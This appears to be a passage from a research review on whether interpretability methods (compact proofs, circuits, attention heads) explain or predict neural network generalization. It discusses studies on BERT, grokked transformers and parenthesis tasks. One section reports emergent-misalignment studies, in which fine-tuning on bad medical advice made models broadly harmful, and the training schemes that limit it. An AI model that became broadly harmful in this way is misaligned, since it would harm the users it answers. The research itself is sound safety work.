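*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explores how to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each task. A crosscoder is an auxiliary model that describes a network's activations at many layers using one shared list of features. In principle, one can turn these features into a proof by bounding the error at each layer and carrying the bound forward to the next. In a test on a small language model that writes simple stories, the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, although the bounds were informative within a single layer of neurons. Part of the error came from several features affecting the same neuron at once. Changing the crosscoder's training raised the strongest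 feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the activations almost as well as before.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports automated methods that find circuits in image-processing networks and prove that each circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. This addresses a weakness of ordinary circuit research, which usually tests agreement on a limited set of examples. But the proofs only show that the circuit and the network give matching outputs, which could be wrong.

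### Why checking every pair doesn't explain anything

Checking all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113 is quick, so a compact proof is unnecessary in practice. But Yip and colleagues call this kind of check a "null interpretation".

The results would be the same for a Clock network, a Pizza network, or a lookup table if each got every sum right. A much shorter proof has to use a property that many pairs share, such as the fact that the logits depend on $a+b-c$ through a few cosines. Gross and colleagues therefore use proof length as a rough measure of understanding. Their shorter proofs also tended to give higher guarantees for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

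A short proof with a high guarantee is good evidence that an explanation is accurate. A weak guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation might be wrong or the proof might handle small errors crudely.

The comparison also shows that deducing a result is not enough to explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 account, in which a scientific explanation is a valid deduction with at least one general law among its premises. A compact proof nearly fits this account, since it combines a general theorem about networks with the weights of a particular one. But checking every pair also nearly fits, because it relies on the general truth that counting correct answers over all inputs gives the accuracy. The compact proof explains more because it draws on how the network computes its answers.

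### Functions or inputs

A uniform convergence bound and a compact proof can both yield a statement such as "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs", but by very different methods.

| | Uniform convergence bound | Compact proof |
|---|---|---|
| Holds for | Every function in a class, for most random training sets | One set of weights |
| Requires | A random training sample and a class chosen in advance | The weights and a definition of the right answer for every input |
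| Allows changes to | The number of examples, the labels, the function that training returns | The weights |
| Can ignore | How the network computes its answers | How the network was trained |

A compact proof addresses the trained-network question. After altering a component, researchers can rerun the same program to get a valid guarantee for the altered network. But like the circuit it is based on, the proof doesn't explain why some training sets are large enough for generalization and others aren't.

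Mohamadi and colleagues' guarantee addresses that question and part of the general one, since it covers every network of a certain kind with small enough weights, whatever its random seed or circuit. It answers the training question only conditionally. If training finds small weights that fit enough pairs, the network can't fail on most of the others, but the guarantee doesn't explain why training finds such weights. It also doesn't identify which pairs a network will get wrong, whereas the Pizza circuit explains why errors concentrate at certain values of $a-b$.

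An interventionist should be careful about treating the quantities in a bound as causes. Replacing the class of 1,442,897 rules with the class of all functions raises the limit from 0.048 to 2.8 but does not change the network, because the class exists only in the analysis. Changing the number of training examples, however, is a real intervention. When Nagarajan and Kolter added examples, test error fell while the bounds they tested rose. This result counts heavily against those bounds as explanations, although they may still be valid, since an upper limit can rise while the error beneath it falls.

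Both approaches are limited because they must cover the worst case. A uniform bound must allow for the most misleading function in the class, and a compact proof must allow for the most harmful combination of unexplained errors. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. Simon and colleagues describe a similar shift in deep learning theory toward accurate predictions of average behavior. Such predictions would be easier to test against real networks but would lack the certainty of a proof.

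The two approaches could be most useful together when nobody knows the right rule. A compact proof needs a definition of the right answer, which is easy to give for sums but not for photographs of dogs and trucks, but a uniform bound needs only labeled examples. One way to combine them might be to adopt Negrea and colleagues' idea of a surrogate and use the circuit alone in place of the full network.

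Suppose an unknown process labels pairs of numbers, and researchers decide before seeing any data to consider rules of the form $xa+yb+z$ modulo 113. They train a network on 3,830 random pairs and find a circuit that computes $5a+17b+3$. This rule disagrees with 2% of the training labels, so the uniform bound limits its error over all pairs to 6.8% with 95% confidence. If a compact proof also showed that the full network differs from its circuit on at most 1% of pairs, the network's own error would be at most 7.8%. This result would rely on the circuit to identify what the network computes and on the statistics to limit how often that computation is wrong.

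Researchers cannot yet do either step for networks that classify photographs. They would need to choose, in advance, a small class of circuits that includes whatever the network learns. They would also need to prove that the rest of the network rarely changes the answer, which is very hard because errors build up from layer to layer.

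## Do circuits predict or control generalization outside modular arithmetic?

No account of a language model is as complete as the Fourier account of modular addition, so researchers studying language models, or small networks trained on language-like tasks, have tested narrower claims about internal structure. Some changed a structure during training to see whether the model still acquired the ability that seemed to depend on it. Others used a circuit to explain why a network fails on certain inputs, or used patterns inside many networks to predict how each would treat a new kind of input.

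Several of these tests use out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a different kind from the training data. The generalization gap doesn't measure performance on these inputs, so two networks can both have a gap near zero and still give opposite answers on all of them.

### Changing attention while a language model trains

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments behind Saphra's example of attention heads that specialize in grammar. The researchers trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, on Wikipedia and a collection of books. To measure this specialization, they picked the best head for each grammatical relation and counted how often its strongest attention fell on the right word.

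They measured grammatical ability separately, using 67,000 pairs of sentences with one grammatical sentence in each pair. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model is right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%.

In ordinary training, the attention structure appeared within a brief period, and grammar scores started to rise soon afterwards. That order suggests that the ability depends on the structure, but some third change could have produced both. To find out, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

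$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting missing words. The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma$ measures the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Attention structure | Word-prediction loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
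|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training lowered grammatical accuracy by 7 points at 100,000 steps and by 13 at 300,000, although the standard errors at 300,000 steps were as large as 5 points. Promoting the structure did not clearly improve final grammar, and it made word prediction much worse. After brief further training on other language tasks, the promoted models scored 59% instead of 74%.

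More of the structure isn't always better. Chen and colleagues suggest that it only has to reach a threshold, because grammar began to improve in models where the structure was promoted before it had finished developing. If 25 ordinary BERT models had all passed that threshold, this could also explain why the strength of the structure didn't correlate with grammar across them.

From about step 6,000, the suppressed models instead learned another strategy, which seems to rely on more distant words, and their predictions improved. If the researchers lifted the penalty before this happened, the attention structure appeared quickly and the model was at least as good as an ordinary one. If they lifted it well afterwards, the structure never appeared suddenly as it usually does. Lifting it during the change produced the worst models. The two strategies therefore seem to compete, but both help with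 new text, whereas with a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, only the generalizing one does.

This experiment addresses the training question in a way that ablating a finished model can't, because a finished model has no chance to learn a substitute for the removed part. The suppressed models had hundreds of thousands of training steps to learn one and only partly succeeded, since their grammar stayed above chance but below normal.

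The penalty might also have changed something closely tied to the attention structure, and that could be the real cause. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that grammar improved only after the structure appeared, even when they changed its timing. They showed that the structure matters for learning grammar, but they didn't trace the algorithm by which attention to related words leads a model to prefer "themselves" to "himself", which is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in circuits.

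### A circuit that explains a failure

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, traced a circuit in small transformers that had to combine two facts. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The researchers invented 2,000 people and other entities, gave each one 20 random facts like these, and trained an eight-layer transformer to complete both single facts and two-step combinations.

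The training data contained all the individual facts, but 5% of them never appeared in a combination. It included only some of the possible combinations of the other 95%. One test used new combinations of facts from the 95%, and the out-of-distribution test used combinations of facts from the 5%.

Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when accuracy on the first test was at most 9.2%. Accuracy on that test came close to perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps, so the network grokked. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution test was still zero after 2 million steps.

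To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues used a version of the interchange intervention, swapping in activations from an input with one symbol changed and counting how often the answer changed. They found that the lower layers look up the first fact and pass the intermediate answer, Michelle, to the upper layers, which look up the second fact, her year of birth. The first lookup was present before grokking, and the second developed during it.

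This circuit explains why the network fails the out-of-distribution test. The upper layers can't access facts stored in the lower layers, so they need their own copy of every fact used in the second step. Training doesn't lead them to store a fact that never appears in that step. If Michelle's year of birth is one of the facts set aside, the network can retrieve it for a direct query about Michelle, but not for a query about Barack's wife. The researchers confirmed that on these inputs, the middle of the network still held the right intermediate answer and the right second relation, so the failure is in the second lookup.

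They also trained networks to compare two entities, for example by judging which of two people is older. They again left some facts out of the training comparisons, this time 10%, but the networks still compared those facts correctly. The circuit looks up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, and the upper layers only compare them. The network therefore needs just one stored copy of each fact, and it makes no difference whether that fact appeared in a comparison during training.

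The explanation suggests letting the upper layers use the facts stored in the lower layers, so Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share their weights with the first four. These networks learned to combine the facts set aside, though much more slowly than they learned ordinary combinations.

This is a stronger result than an ablation that damages performance, because knowledge of the circuit led to a change that made a network succeed where it had failed completely. It isn't decisive, since sharing weights also halves the number of distinct layers, which could affect generalization in other ways. The researchers report the modified network's accuracy but not its circuit. Tracing that network's second lookup would show whether the lookup reads the shared facts.

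The experiments are also relevant to the idea that training favors circuits that need less weight. With 2,000 entities there are 40,000 single facts. If the training set has nine times as many combinations as single facts outside the 5%, memorizing everything means storing about 382,000 items. A circuit with two lookups needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Raising the ratio of combinations to facts increases the number of items to memorize but not the limit for the two-lookup circuit, and networks generalized sooner when the ratio was higher. Adding entities at the same ratio raises both numbers by the same factor, and this did not change how far generalization lagged behind memorization.

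Wang and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data matters, rather than a critical dataset size. The two ideas may be compatible. In modular addition, the Fourier circuit doesn't have to store anything more when training pairs are added, whereas each new entity in Wang and colleagues' data adds 20 facts that any circuit must store. Counting facts is also only a rough substitute for measuring the norm that each circuit needs.

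### Predicting which rule a network will follow

Wang and colleagues explained an out-of-distribution failure after observing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict out-of-distribution behavior from how networks process ordinary inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses, using training data that fitted two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one.

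| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Training and ordinary tests |
| `(()))` | Reject | Reject | Training and ordinary tests |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | Out-of-distribution test |

All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary test strings, but they classified the out-of-distribution strings differently. Sixty-six accepted every one, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. Eighteen others classified these strings by whether the first character was an opening parenthesis. They can't have classified ordinary strings this way, because they would have gotten many wrong. All 18 had a single layer and no weight decay. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data sometimes changed a network's result on the out-of-distribution test by more than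 90 percentage points.

The researchers then looked at attention from the marker at the end of each string. In `())(`, the third symbol breaks the nesting rule because closing parentheses outnumber opening ones by that point. Some heads gave every position that breaks the rule more attention than any position that doesn't, or the reverse. If a head did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings with both kinds of position, the researchers predicted that the network would follow the nesting rule on out-of-distribution strings.

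The method worked well for the 180 networks with two or three layers. Of the networks with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. But only 68% of all the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so the method missed the other 32%.

To test whether they needed to look inside a network to predict its rule, Li and colleagues also tried predicting it from the network's depth, width and weight decay. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random network that follows the nesting rule above a random one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On randomly chosen held-out networks, predictions from these settings scored 0.95 and predictions from the heads scored 0.85. But when the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that the method hadn't been fitted on, the settings gave a score of 0.54 and the heads 0.73.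 Looking inside therefore helped most when the method hadn't been fitted on similar networks.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the network must produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The network could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since they are the same word in the training sentences. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" but the main clause's is "does". Networks with an early attention head that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary tended to move the correct word in such sentences, and this predictor scored 0.76 on held-out networks.

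### Why a good predictor need not be a cause

To test whether the heads controlled generalization or only predicted it, Li and colleagues made every head in the parenthesis networks attend equally to all earlier positions.

The result depended on the kind of head. Some heads always gave more attention to positions that break the nesting rule. Flattening attention in networks with these heads made them follow the rule less often, as one would expect if the heads helped to carry it out. Other heads attended to whichever positions matched the last one, so they favored rule-breaking positions only if the last position also broke the rule. Networks with these heads were also more likely to follow the nesting rule, but flattening their attention made them follow it more often, so the heads apparently worked against the rule even though their presence predicted it.

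Because every head was flattened at once, the change might have come from other heads. That is less likely because flattening one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. A more serious problem is that the heads in these results were sorted by their behavior on out-of-distribution strings, while the main predictions used behavior on ordinary strings. About a quarter of the heads that matched the last position on ordinary strings switched to favoring rule-breaking positions on out-of-distribution strings. When the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on ordinary strings, flattening attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds of head. The heads that suppressed the rule still predicted it well, but they weren't exactly the heads used for the main predictions.

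In the question-forming networks, flattening the heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. At least under this test, these heads seem to indicate generalization without controlling it.

The pattern can predict that a network follows the rule without causing it to do so. Prediction relies on comparing networks with and without the pattern, and requires only that the pattern and the rule usually occur together. They might do so because the same training process produces both. Li and colleagues suggest that the suppressing heads could be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or could malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Testing whether the pattern causes the rule requires changing the pattern in a network and comparing the network before and after. Strengthening a head that suppresses the nesting rule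 could weaken the rule, even if the head's presence predicts it.

This kind of prediction can also fail when people act on it. If researchers trained new networks with a penalty on the attention pattern, as Chen and colleagues did for grammar, the pattern could disappear while the rule remained. The correlation holds only for networks trained in roughly the same way as those used to establish it.

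Causal tests have a similar weakness when researchers run them only on familiar inputs. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but changed out-of-distribution accuracy substantially. The sizes of the two effects were weakly correlated across networks (0.24). A part that seems unnecessary on familiar inputs may therefore matter a lot on others, perhaps because the network has a backup that works only on familiar inputs.

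Causal mechanisms can still be good predictors of generalization. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether language models' answers would be correct on five tasks. In one, the model judged whether a price fell within a range, and they made the task unfamiliar by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their best method takes the activations that encode a key intermediate step on the new input and inserts them into the model's run on a familiar input. If this reproduces the model's answer to the new input, that answer probably came from the mechanism that works on familiar inputs, so they predict that it is correct. On unfamiliar inputs, this method improved the average score (the same kind of score Li and colleagues used) by 13.84% over earlier methods, most of which used the model's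 confidence or internal features chosen without regard to their causal role.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) tests whether a model uses the same circuit for different versions of a task. Sun ranked the connections in a language model with 2 billion parameters by how much they mattered for adding numbers of different lengths, then compared the rankings. The model relied on noticeably different connections depending on whether the first or second number was longer. Its accuracy also differed between these cases, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum. This link between connections and accuracy is a correlation within one model, and a ranking of connections doesn't identify an algorithm. Using the same circuit also isn't always desirable, since a model evaluating logical expressions should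 do something different when parentheses change the order of operations.

### Broad and narrow solutions in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict this effect.

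A model trained on bad medical advice can fit the data in at least two ways. It can give bad advice only about medicine, or it can become harmful in general. In experiments, ordinary fine-tuning led to the second. After training on 6,000 examples, a model gave harmful answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't limit the harm to medicine. The model still became broadly harmful when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and with a smaller share of bad examples it learned neither behavior properly.

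To force the narrow solution, they added a penalty for changing the model's behavior outside medicine:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}} + \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's, computed here on questions about other subjects. $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. With the penalty, a model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no harmful answers to the general questions, so the model can represent the narrow solution of giving bad advice only on medicine.

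They then compared the two solutions. To measure efficiency, they scaled the weights added by fine-tuning up and down and recorded the training loss at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller norm. To measure stability, they added random noise to the same weights, and the narrow solution's loss rose faster. Finally, they removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them on the medical advice, and the models became broadly harmful again.

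Soligo and colleagues conclude that training favors the broad solution because it is more efficient and more stable. This resembles the efficiency account of grokking, and the last experiment resembles ungrokking, since in both a network moves away from a learned solution when the training conditions change. The broad solution's lower loss is limited evidence for their conclusion, because the penalty restricts what the model can learn and a solution found under it would probably fit the medical examples less well anyway. The noise test is more informative because it measures how quickly the loss rises, not how low it starts.

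The experiments also don't show why training returned to the broad solution. It had a lower loss, a smaller norm and more resistance to noise than the narrow solution, and any of these could be the cause. The narrow solution may have a higher loss because it has to recognize medical questions, and when it fails to, the model gives the training answer a very low probability. Researchers could test this by making the subject of each question more or less obvious and checking whether the difference in loss changes.

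*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 ordinary training schedules, with one model and one subject, to see whether any would avoid emergent misalignment. None made the model less broadly harmful while keeping the training loss as low. This fits the idea that the broad solution is the easiest way to reach a low loss, at least for that model.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced broad misalignment in its experiments, but the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. A few good examples at first appeared to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that result came from differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could switch the model between harmful and harmless repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Efficiency comparisons could have a similar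 problem if part of the broad solution's advantage comes from incidental features of the examples.

Soligo and colleagues found that different fine-tuned models converged on the same linear representation of general misalignment, a direction in activation space, and they could use this direction to control the behavior. The direction alone is not a circuit, which would also specify how earlier layers compute it and how later layers turn it into a harmful answer. The explanation of why training produced the broad solution therefore rests on measurements of whole solutions, not on an algorithm.

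The broad solution also generalizes in the ordinary sense of carrying over to new questions, but it produces behavior nobody wanted. Efficiency may explain how widely a learned behavior spreads, but it doesn't make that behavior right. Similarly, a network with small weights can fit the wrong rule for addition when there are too few examples.

### What larger models make harder

Each of these studies was easier than studying a large language model would be. The fact-combining networks had eight layers and learned from an invented world in which the researchers knew every fact. The parenthesis networks were small enough that researchers could train hundreds of them, and the researchers knew the two possible rules in advance. Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder to apply to larger models, where single attention heads matter less and nobody has a list of the rules a model might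 have learned. Training hundreds of copies of a leading language model to establish a correlation would also be far too expensive.

The number of connections between components also grows quickly with model size. By Sun's way of counting, a model with 2 billion parameters has over 79,000 connections, and one with 8 billion has over 1.5 million. Sun also notes that searching for the smallest circuit that preserves a model's performance is computationally intractable, so researchers use approximations. The circuit they find can depend heavily on how they measure performance and how large a drop they allow. Even after ranking all the connections, they still have to work out what the important ones compute.

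*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announces a competition on models that solve olympiad mathematics problems. Given a problem that a model has solved, entrants must use the model's internals to predict whether it would still succeed on altered versions. As starting points for entrants to improve on, the organizers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, neither of which uses a circuit. A classifier trained on the model's activations was right about 58% of the time, and one based on signs of the model's confidence was right about 69% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

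Predictions like these can be useful without a complete explanation, but they can't show why a model answers every new input correctly, as the Fourier account does for modular addition. Researchers may describe one circuit in a language model correctly and still not know whether other parts of the model will override it on a new input.
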